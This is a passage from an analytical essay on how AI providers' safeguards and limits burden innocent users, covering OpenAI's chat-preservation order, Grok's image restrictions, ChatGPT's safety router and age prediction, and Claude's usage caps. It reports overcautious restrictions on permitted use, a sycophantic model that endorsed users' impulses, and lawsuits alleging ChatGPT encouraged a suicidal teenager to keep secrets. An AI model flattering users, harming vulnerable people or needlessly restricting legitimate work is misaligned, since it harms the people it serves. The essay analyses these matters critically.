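OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) replaced it with one covering only accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them news sites. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

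The same conflict arose when the publishers asked to see chats. OpenAI wanted to search for chats involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. The judges instead made it produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), so nearly all the users whose chats the publishers' side received will have had nothing to do with the dispute. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked for sanctions (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order. In November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

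### Suspending accounts

A provider can spare innocent users by acting against only those who misuse the model. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) reports that X says it does this and refers people who seek child sexual abuse material to the police. Suspending an account requires no identity check and doesn't affect other users if the provider picks the right accounts. But a person suspended by mistake loses the whole service, which is much worse than losing one kind of edit.

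But a suspension comes after the harm. The Times estimated that Grok was posting about 8,000 sexualised images of women an hour. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of terrorist and hateful posts within 24 hours on average. If X had handled reports of the sexualised images at that speed, Grok would have posted about 200,000 more before X dealt with an average report.

Suspended users can also come back. Suppose an offender makes *k* harmful images before each suspension and opens a new account afterwards with probability *r*. The expected total is

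k(1 + r + r² + …) = k / (1 − r)

With *k* at 20 and *r* at 0.8, each offender makes 100 images on average. If new accounts are harder to get and *r* drops to 0.2, the average falls to 25. Requiring payment probably lowers *r*, since a card is harder to replace than an email address, and this is the best argument for what xAI did on 9 January. But it doesn't prevent the 20 images made before the first suspension, and it shuts out everyone who can't or won't pay.

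### Verified access

Some providers instead reserve a risky feature for people whose identity and purpose they have checked, as Anthropic does with exploit writing in Fable 5.1. OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

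To pass the check, applicants have to hand over documents or proof of employment, which the provider then has to protect. A leak would harm people who were trying to follow the rules. Age checks on ordinary users raise the same worry on a much larger scale. Approval also takes time, so a security engineer may not get access in time to respond to an attack. Students, volunteers who maintain free software and researchers without an employer may have a good reason to use the feature but no document to prove it.

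Verified access can exclude more people with a legitimate need than it helps. If 30 percent of them apply and the provider accepts 90 percent of those applicants, 73 percent of the whole group is still blocked.

The usefulness of a check also depends on what it can prove. In security work, a person's employer and job are good evidence of whether she has permission to attack a system, but they don't show whether the woman in a photograph agreed to let someone undress her. A Grok user with a verified name and a paid account could still abuse a classmate's picture, though he would be easier to prosecute. xAI would need to verify the consent of the person pictured, and that would be slow and easy to fake.

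### When a rule for everyone is defensible

| Measure | Innocent people who lose something | What a determined offender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Those the provider suspends by mistake | Open another account |
| Paid access | Everyone who doesn't pay | Pay |
| Verified access | Those who don't apply, fail the check or have to wait | Borrow or steal a verified account |
| Blocking certain content for all | Those with a harmless use for that content | Disguise the request or use another tool |

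A blanket rule makes most sense when even one misuse does severe, irreversible damage, when the provider can't identify offenders in advance, and when a suspended person can easily return. All three were true of Grok. Images that have spread across X keep circulating after the account behind them is gone. The block prevents few legitimate edits, and people can make most of those with other software. Applying the block to everyone was therefore right, and the main complaint against xAI is that it waited to do so. Its subscriber rule is much harder to defend, because it took every image feature away from free accounts and still sold access to the abusive ones.

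The case for the preservation order is weaker. The alleged harm was lost subscription revenue, which a court can compensate with money, and nobody had shown that the offenders existed. The order does have some support, because deletion is permanent. If OpenAI had kept deleting chats during the dispute, a later finding that the publishers were right would have come too late to recover them. That risk justifies holding everything briefly while someone checks whether deleted chats differ from the rest, and Wang invited proposals for such a check within three days of her order. It hardly justifies a hold of four and a half months, or including businesses to which the publishers' theory could not apply.

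A blanket rule also lets innocent users avoid identifying themselves to the provider. Someone who would have used a blocked edit twice a year may prefer losing it to sending xAI her passport. For a security engineer who needs a blocked feature every day, a check that takes a week is worth the wait. If the provider offers no such check, she loses the feature because of other people's misuse for as long as the rule lasts.

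## ChatGPT's protections for distressed and young users

OpenAI has restricted ChatGPT to protect users who weren't misusing it, mainly people in a mental health crisis and anyone under 18. It can't reliably identify these users, so many of the protections affect others too. Since September 2025, some adults have received answers from a stricter model than the one they chose. Since January 2026, others have had to either accept the limits set for teenagers or send a selfie or an ID to a verification company.

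### The lawsuits and OpenAI's estimates

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he took his own life, sued OpenAI in California. They claim that ChatGPT's warm way of talking encouraged him, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). They also allege that it urged him not to tell adults what he was going through, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification*. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported on a 56-year-old man who committed a murder-suicide after ChatGPT indulged his paranoia.

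More cases followed. By February 2026 a court had combined a number of them into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file others, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asks people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out much of what happened. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports that Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly released an unsafe product. All of these are allegations. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already ill or desperate, so a death after long conversations doesn't by itself show what the conversations contributed.

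On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users in distress. The last column below converts these shares to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* did the same.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
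|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

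To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how much real traffic matched. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. One reason is that a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. If 700 of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The measured share would be 0.16 percent, more than twice the true 0.07 percent. A detector strict enough to avoid false alarms could instead miss half the real cases and give a share of 0.035 percent. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but gave no error rates or ranges, so the figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

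The figures also count signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would be in crisis in any given week whatever software they used.

Weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over time. The share of users who show suicidal signs over a year would be 0.15 percent if they were the same people every week, and 7.8 percent if they were different people every week. The actual share must be somewhere in between, and the higher it is, the less sense it makes to think of vulnerable users as a small, fixed group.

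### The safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could send sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 built for such conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router assessed each message separately, so the user's normal model could answer the next one. ChatGPT would identify the active model only if the user asked.

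OpenAI first presented the router as a response to "acute distress". The Decoder describes a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that the router also often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Users complained that the unannounced switching was patronising and made it hard to distinguish protecting children from restricting everyone.

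Lex's review shows that this happened, but not how often. OpenAI's later estimates suggest why it would be common. The three kinds of distress appeared in at most 0.09 percent of messages, even if no message showed more than one kind. If, for illustration, the router switched 1 percent of messages, at least 91 percent of those would show none of these signs.

A message switched to another model still gets an answer, possibly a better one, so switching one by mistake does little harm. Someone describing a breakup may notice only that the tone has suddenly changed. But not telling users about the switch added to the harm without protecting anyone. A short notice would have explained the change, though it could also have alarmed some distressed users, so it would have needed careful wording.

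By late October, OpenAI had also retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people toward professional care. It had made crisis hotlines easier to find and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. Retraining affects everyone who uses the default model, including people whose messages would never have triggered the router.

In an October post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, Altman admitted that restrictions OpenAI had adopted because of mental health concerns had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He thought the seriousness of the issue had justified the restrictions. He added that OpenAI could now safely relax most of them because it had reduced the serious mental health problems and had new tools.

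Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence of a spillover, because the provider itself said which users lost something and why. He didn't say how many users were affected or how much they lost. He was also announcing a less restrictive product that many customers wanted, which gave him a reason to stress how restrictive the old one had been.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

To relax the rules for adults, OpenAI needs to know which users are adults. On 16 September 2025 it announced that it was building an age-prediction system and would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. It began using the system on consumer accounts on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later.

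OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the system's signals, including the account's age, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the person gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. No single signal proves a user's age. A nurse who opened an account last week, works nights and asks for help with an exam could look a lot like a schoolchild.

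When the system estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT limits gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI says that when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". Adults whose age is unclear can therefore face the same limits as minors, and an account with adult access can lose it if the estimate changes.

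In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the teen setting, adding study tools, reminders to take breaks, and prompts that steer students away from copying homework answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places users in this setting if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system judges them to be under 18. The setting has no adverts, which also benefits adults placed there by mistake.

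An adult misjudged to be a teen can remove the teen limits by verifying her age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she verifies her age, OpenAI stops predicting it. She can also skip the check and keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits.

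The check takes many adults a few minutes, but some object to it on principle. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adult subscribers had been put in the teen setting, and quotes one who would rather cancel his subscription than send a selfie. Some feared that OpenAI was preparing to identify everybody. Persona's deletion rule limits what a later leak could expose, but to recover access they already had, people have to trust a company they didn't choose.

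### How many adults the system might misjudge

OpenAI has not published a rate for adults wrongly treated as minors. The only error rate in the press is for minors classified as adults, which The Wall Street Journal found happened about 12 percent of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that this was the rate at one point and that OpenAI described its system's performance as in line with industry standards. It also reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million would be classified as adults.

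The number of misjudged adults can still be worked out for different assumed rates. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If 100 million of them are teenagers, 800 million are adults. Let *f* be the share of adults the system misjudges, and suppose that it correctly places 88 percent of teenagers. The share of people in the teen setting who are really adults is then

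800f / (800f + 88)

with the numbers in millions.

| Adults misjudged (assumed) | Adults in the teen setting | Adults' share of the teen setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 8% |
| 3% | 24 million | 21% |
| 5% | 40 million | 31% |
| 12% | 96 million | 52% |

These counts are from before anyone verifies their age, and they are somewhat too high because they include every weekly user, though the system does not estimate everyone's age. Because so many users are adults, more adults than teenagers would land in the teen setting if the system were wrong about adults as often as it was reportedly wrong about teenagers. Even a 1 percent error rate would affect 8 million people.

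As with Anthropic's classifiers, a stricter setting would catch more of the teenagers who are now missed, but it would also wrongly treat more adults as teenagers. Better signals of age could reduce both errors, but the most reliable one is an ID, which is also what many people are least willing to provide.

An independent test reported in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) suggests that the system still misses teenagers. Testers from the American children's media group registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13, and ChatGPT repeated that age back to them, but it never moved an account into the teen setting.

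The test covered too few accounts to give an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on account history. Even so, a user's direct statement that she is 13 is much stronger evidence of her age than the times of day she is active, and OpenAI could act on it without inconveniencing many adults. Together with TechRadar's report, the test suggests that the system was making both kinds of mistake in 2026.

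### The adult mode that never launched

In the same October 2025 post, Altman promised erotica for verified adults by around December. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban thought the plan could badly backfire because parents would not trust OpenAI's age filters. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026), the launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026. When OpenAI told its council of mental health advisers in January that it was going ahead, they unanimously opposed the plan. Engadget reports that one adviser cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

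OpenAI delayed the feature in early March and then put it on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to first study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Staff worried about attachment and about exposing minors to sexual content, while investors saw a lot of risk for little revenue. OpenAI also had trouble training models on sexual material after teaching them to avoid it. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

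Other users were only part of the reason that adults who wanted the erotica feature didn't get it. Even if every teenager had given their true age, OpenAI would still have faced the worries about attachment, the training problems and the doubtful investors. OpenAI could also have dealt with the age problem by requiring ID from anyone who wanted erotica, so that nobody else had to prove their age. That would not have addressed the advisers' concern about emotional dependence, which applied to adults too.

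### Whether the protections have helped

OpenAI estimates that after the October 2025 update, ChatGPT fell short of the company's standards 65 percent less often in real conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicide, and about 80 percent less often in those involving emotional reliance. OpenAI also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

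The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Their disagreement doesn't invalidate a difference this large, but it shows that professional opinion partly determines what counts as a good answer to someone in crisis.

The most striking numbers come from automated tests and are the least reliable. On hard mental health conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27 percent with the previous GPT-5 to 92 percent with the new one. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50 to 97 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built these tests around cases that existing models handled badly, which favours any new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of conversations. If a tester collects only the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores zero on them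 and the second scores about 90 percent.

The estimates from real conversations are less exposed to this problem, although OpenAI both wrote the standard and measured the results. An outside test partly supports them. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and three rival chatbots, using teen accounts where possible. It acknowledged improvements in suicide prevention but found failures on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

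Its 2026 assessment compared ChatGPT's responses to the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and counted how often ChatGPT offered a crisis resource.

| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
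|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, for suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT did worse on most of these measures after a launch that OpenAI had presented as stronger protection. Results varied widely by subject. Hotline referrals rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use but fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression. The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and generally didn't supply methods of self-harm.

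Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen setting may not have caused the decline. The accounts in the first round already had OpenAI's earlier protections for teenagers, so the comparison measures what changed in August 2026, not whether teenagers are safer with the protections than without them. A test on matching adult accounts would come closer to measuring that.

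Alerts to parents worked poorly in tests. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Testers discussed the same subjects for weeks on other accounts, which produced four alerts in all. Two arrived hours or days after the first serious disclosure.

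These tests all measure what ChatGPT wrote or whether it sent an alert. They don't measure what happened to users afterward, such as whether someone called the hotline or survived. Better answers probably help some people, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

### Changing the product for everyone to protect a few

Defenders of the protections can say that the harm may be irreversible and that OpenAI can't tell in advance who is at risk. A person may hide her distress, or show it only in a conversation that has already gone wrong. Opt-in protections wouldn't reach many of the adults at risk. OpenAI lets adults choose extra safety settings, and in February 2026 it was planning to let them name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT would notify if they seemed to need support. People who expect a crisis may use these tools, but someone entering a manic episode may feel better than ever and see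 no reason to. If adults could instead turn off the default protections, those most attached to the chatbot might be among the first to do so.

Critics answer that adults lose candour, privacy and choice. A novelist the system mistakes for a teenager can't write a violent scene as role play, and a grieving man who wants to talk at length may get a more guarded reply than he would like. Adults who refuse to send a selfie to Persona can stay restricted for as long as they use the service. Elgan (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, treating the teen version as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults.

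The strength of each case depends on how much a protection reduces the danger and how much less useful it makes ChatGPT for everyone else. By OpenAI's estimate, there are about 666 other users for each one who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a protection makes ChatGPT one cent less useful per week to each of the others, the total loss is $6.66 per person at risk. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the protection makes up for that loss when it lowers that person's chance of dying that week by one in 1.5 million. If the others each lose a dollar's worth of usefulness, it has to lower the chance by about one in 15,000.

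A measure such as showing a hotline number when someone mentions suicide hardly affects other users, so a small benefit is enough to justify it. Training the model not to endorse delusions also takes little from most people, and many would prefer it. Weak evidence is enough to justify both. A colder tone in every conversation or a ban on whole subjects burdens other users much more, so OpenAI would need to show a real reduction in harm. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI's restrictions before October 2025 included some of these more burdensome measures.

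The router is easier to defend than a general restriction because it leaves most messages alone, and OpenAI could have removed much of the objection by telling users about each switch. Age prediction is harder to judge. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media supported a separate setting for minors at its launch, but wanted to know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. The group's later test found that it didn't detect them at all. If that result is typical, the system does little about the teenagers it was meant to find, while still restricting adults it mistakes for minors. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing both error rates.

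### Who causes the cost

A distressed person's use of ChatGPT can change the policy for everyone else, so it counts as a cause in the formal sense of the opening section. But it is odd to describe her as harming the other users, because if the lawsuits are right, the product harmed her first. Similarly, when a carmaker recalls a model and the repair makes it slower, few of the other owners would blame the people injured in crashes, since the maker could not safely have sold the faster car.

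OpenAI, rather than its distressed users, decided how widely the router should act and how to treat users whose age was in doubt, and it had its own legal risk and reputation to consider. The lawsuits may be wrong, and some of the deaths might have happened without ChatGPT, but that doesn't change who made these decisions. Teenagers are a more mixed case because those who lie about their age, unlike those who don't, make it harder for OpenAI to trust adults who give their true age.

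These protections can also harm the vulnerable people they are meant to help. Someone who finds it easier to talk to ChatGPT at night than to wake a relative may feel rejected when a more guarded model takes over. If they stop using ChatGPT as a result, it can no longer direct them to help.

Other users may also have contributed to the danger. Ratings from ordinary users helped make ChatGPT flattering in April 2025, and that version endorsed users' doubts and impulses. In August 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 because users had complained that it seemed cold. Later that month Adam Raine's parents blamed the warmth of an earlier ChatGPT for encouraging their son. If they are right, the users who wanted a warmer chatbot were unknowingly asking for something that put a few other people at risk.

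## Claude's usage limits and the competition for computing capacity

People who use Claude share Anthropic's computers as well as its model, and when those computers are near capacity, each request slows the others down. Anthropic has responded mainly by limiting how much each subscriber can use. It added weekly limits in August 2025, tightened the limits for busy hours in March 2026 and relaxed them in May, when it rented a large data centre.

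### Weekly caps and peak hours

In July 2025 Anthropic sold Claude to individuals at three flat monthly prices: $20 for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. Each plan had an allowance that reset every five hours. On 28 July the company announced that it would add weekly limits a month later, and estimated that they would apply to fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It said that some people ran Claude Code continuously in the background, and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even $20,000 would equal the monthly fees of 100 subscribers on that plan, although Anthropic probably counted usage at its list prices, which would overstate its own costs.

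VentureBeat reports that under the new caps, most Max 20x subscribers could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so one Sonnet session could run nonstop without reaching the cap. To reach a cap, a subscriber had to run several sessions at once or use Opus heavily. Anthropic also complained of people sharing accounts and reselling access. Many subscribers objected that Anthropic was punishing them for what a few people did.

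In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move use away from busy hours. For two weeks, its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled the five-hour allowance outside 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Before the offer ended, the company also made five-hour allowances run out faster during those hours, but left weekly allowances unchanged. In a statement reproduced in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, Anthropic said that about 7 percent of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before, and advised people with heavy background jobs to run them off-peak.

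According to PiunikaWeb, some subscribers saw their usage meters jump from 52 to 91 percent within minutes, days before an employee explained why in posts on X. He thought a few of the most extreme cases might be bugs.

### Outside agents and new capacity

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps without waiting for a person. OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, lets people run these agents around the clock, and many ran it on a Claude subscription. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing subscriptions to be used this way. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that people could still use Claude with such tools if they paid for each use. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

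A month later, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 of the specialised chips that run AI models. The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing the tool's limits at peak hours for Pro and Max accounts. It then raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent from 13 May to 19 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports a permanent rise of 25 percent from 14 September.

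The timing suggests a shortage of computers caused much of the earlier tightening of limits. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reaches a similar view and quotes Amodei saying Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and had seen "something more like 80x". But the shortage didn't end in May. In July, Anthropic let Max subscribers use only half their allowance on Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by use.

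Anthropic changed its policy on outside agents twice more. In May it said it would allow them on subscriptions again, but with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes an angry response. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), so use through third-party apps "still" counts against the ordinary subscription limits. However, Anthropic's rules as of May barred developers from routing requests through their users' subscription accounts, so it is unclear which outside tools a subscriber can safely use.

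Several usage limits are still in force in November 2026. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a five-hour limit, a weekly limit and a separate weekly limit for Fable, and Anthropic reserves the right to add others "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". Max 20x became Ultra on 30 October. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that Ultra accounts no longer have a five-hour limit once Anthropic has verified them, which is meant to prevent fraud and abuse. Subscribers who reach a limit can pay Anthropic's standard rates to continue.

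The old name "20x" referred only to the five-hour allowance. 梦瑶 (2026), in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”*, puts Ultra's weekly allowance at ten times Pro's. Max has five times Pro's, so all three plans cost $20 a month per Pro-sized weekly allowance, and heavy users get no bulk discount over a full week.

### Why a flat fee invites overuse

A subscriber who hasn't reached her usage limit pays nothing extra for another request, so she has reason to send it if it is worth anything to her. For example, an overnight job worth ten cents to her may use two dollars' worth of computing.

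A flat fee can cover some heavy use because light users pay for more than they use. Suppose that 95 of every 100 subscribers each use $10 of computing a month and the other five use $100 each. The average cost is $14.50, which a $20 fee covers. If the five start running agents and use $1,000 each, the average rises to $59.50. Capping the five users' computing is easier than tripling the fee, because many of the other 95 would leave if the fee tripled, and the average would rise again.

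Agents cause this problem because they remove the natural limits on one person's use, such as the time a person needs to read the answers and sleep. Axios estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

In this example the provider loses money, but nobody waits longer if the servers have room. Anthropic cited both cost and capacity as reasons for its 2025 caps. It called the heaviest use "very costly to support", which is a problem for Anthropic, and told subscribers by email that constant use was "impacting system capacity for all", which is a spillover. A cap that only protects Anthropic's margin is an ordinary decision about what a $200 subscription includes.

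### How much delay one user causes another

The simplest model of congestion has one server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, on average λ (lambda) of them per second. The server can complete μ (mu) per second on average, and the time each one takes varies at random. The mean time that a request spends in the system, including both waiting and processing, is

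T = 1 / (μ − λ)

With a capacity of 100 requests a second and a load of 90, T is 0.1 seconds. To find what extra load does to other people, multiply T by the load, which gives the combined time of all the requests that arrive in one second. A small increase in load raises that total by

d(λT)/dλ = 1/(μ − λ) + λ/(μ − λ)²

The first term is the time the sender of an extra request spends in the system, and the second is the delay she adds for everybody else. Dividing the second by the first gives λ/(μ − λ), which is 9 at a load of 90. At that load, her request takes 0.1 seconds and delays the others by a total of 0.9 seconds, or about a hundredth of a second each.

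| Load (capacity 100) | Sender's own time | Delay added for others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 0.9 s | 9 |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 s | 99 |

At a load of 80 the ratio is only four. The same request can therefore be nearly harmless at a quiet hour but a nuisance to other users at a busy one, and the person sending it can't tell which from her screen.

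Real model serving differs from this because the chips handle many requests together, in batches. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can serve every conversation in the batch. Adding a conversation to a half-full batch costs the others very little. But the chip also has to hold a working record of each conversation, and when its memory or its processing power runs out, new requests have to wait or every conversation in the batch slows down. (Sharing chips and stored text can affect privacy and accuracy too, by other mechanisms.)

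Providers also spread the load over many servers and refuse some requests instead of letting a queue grow without limit. Delays on a real service therefore tend to stay low over a wider range of loads than the formula predicts, then rise steeply. The formula also treats all requests as equal on average, while an agent working through a large codebase can take up far more memory than someone asking for a recipe. The ratio of nine to one illustrates how congestion grows, but it is not an estimate for Claude.

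### Caps, prices, priority and more hardware

Weekly caps are simple and people can plan around them, but they do more to control the provider's costs than to shorten waits. An agent that runs at a quiet hour uses up its owner's allowance while delaying almost nobody. Thousands of light users who log on at the same busy hour delay one another without reaching any cap.

Peak pricing deals with congestion more directly. In the simple queue, if people value their time at one cent a second ($36 an hour), the right charge for the delay a request causes is 0.9 cents at a load of 90 and 0.2 cents at a load of 80. Moving requests to another hour can shorten delays a great deal even if nobody sends fewer of them. Suppose a server with a capacity of 100 has a load of 95 for half the day and 65 for the other half. The average request takes 0.13 seconds. If enough people move their work to make the load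 80 all day, the average falls to 0.05 seconds.

Anthropic's March change worked like peak pricing, except that use at busy times drew down a subscriber's allowance faster instead of charging more money. It probably shifted some background jobs, but it hit people with small allowances hardest. PiunikaWeb reports that Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2 percent of those on Max 20x would notice a real difference. The busy period ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, so it took up most of a developer's morning there, while a developer in London could get work done beforehand by starting before noon. Some subscribers learned of the change only after their allowance had run out, too late to adjust their use.

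Metering, which means charging for each use, stops people from running jobs that cost two dollars but are worth only ten cents to them. It doesn't account for congestion unless the price also rises at busy times. Its main drawback for users is an unpredictable bill. Axios cites a report by The Information that ServiceNow and Uber had used up a year's AI budget by May. Anthropic currently charges a flat fee up to a limit and meters use beyond it, which gives most people a predictable bill and makes the heaviest users pay for their extra use.

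Priority tiers don't create capacity. In the simple queue with a load of 90, if half the requests have priority and the server always deals with them first, interrupting other work if necessary, their mean time falls from 0.1 seconds to 0.018. The mean time for the rest rises to 0.182, and the overall average is still 0.1. Giving priority can still be worthwhile if the favoured requests are more urgent. In April Cherny said that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API" (the API is the pay-per-use service for software developers). That policy ranks people by the product they use, which is a poor guide to urgency, since an OpenClaw user with a deadline got lower priority than someone chatting idly in Anthropic's own app.

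More hardware helps everyone, and even a small increase can help a lot. Raising the capacity of the simple queue from 100 to 110 at a load of 90 halves the mean time. But faster service and higher limits attract more use, just as widened highways attract more traffic. If the load then grows to 100, the mean time returns to its original level.

Idle hardware is also expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, which puts the cost of its SpaceX capacity at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month, though revenue has grown since. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* warns that many of these costs are fixed while most revenue depends on how much customers use.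 Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that those customers can leave at any time. A provider that bought enough computers for its busiest hour would have many of them idle at night, so users are probably better off accepting some congestion at peak times than paying to eliminate it.

If congestion is the only concern, a peak charge announced well in advance seems to be the best of these remedies, along with new hardware as demand grows. Since May, Anthropic has instead dropped the peak charge for Claude Code, and an Ultra subscriber without a five-hour limit can now use a whole week's allowance in one burst at the busiest time. These changes make sense if Anthropic now has spare capacity at those hours, but otherwise they will slow other people's work.

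### "We used what we had bought"

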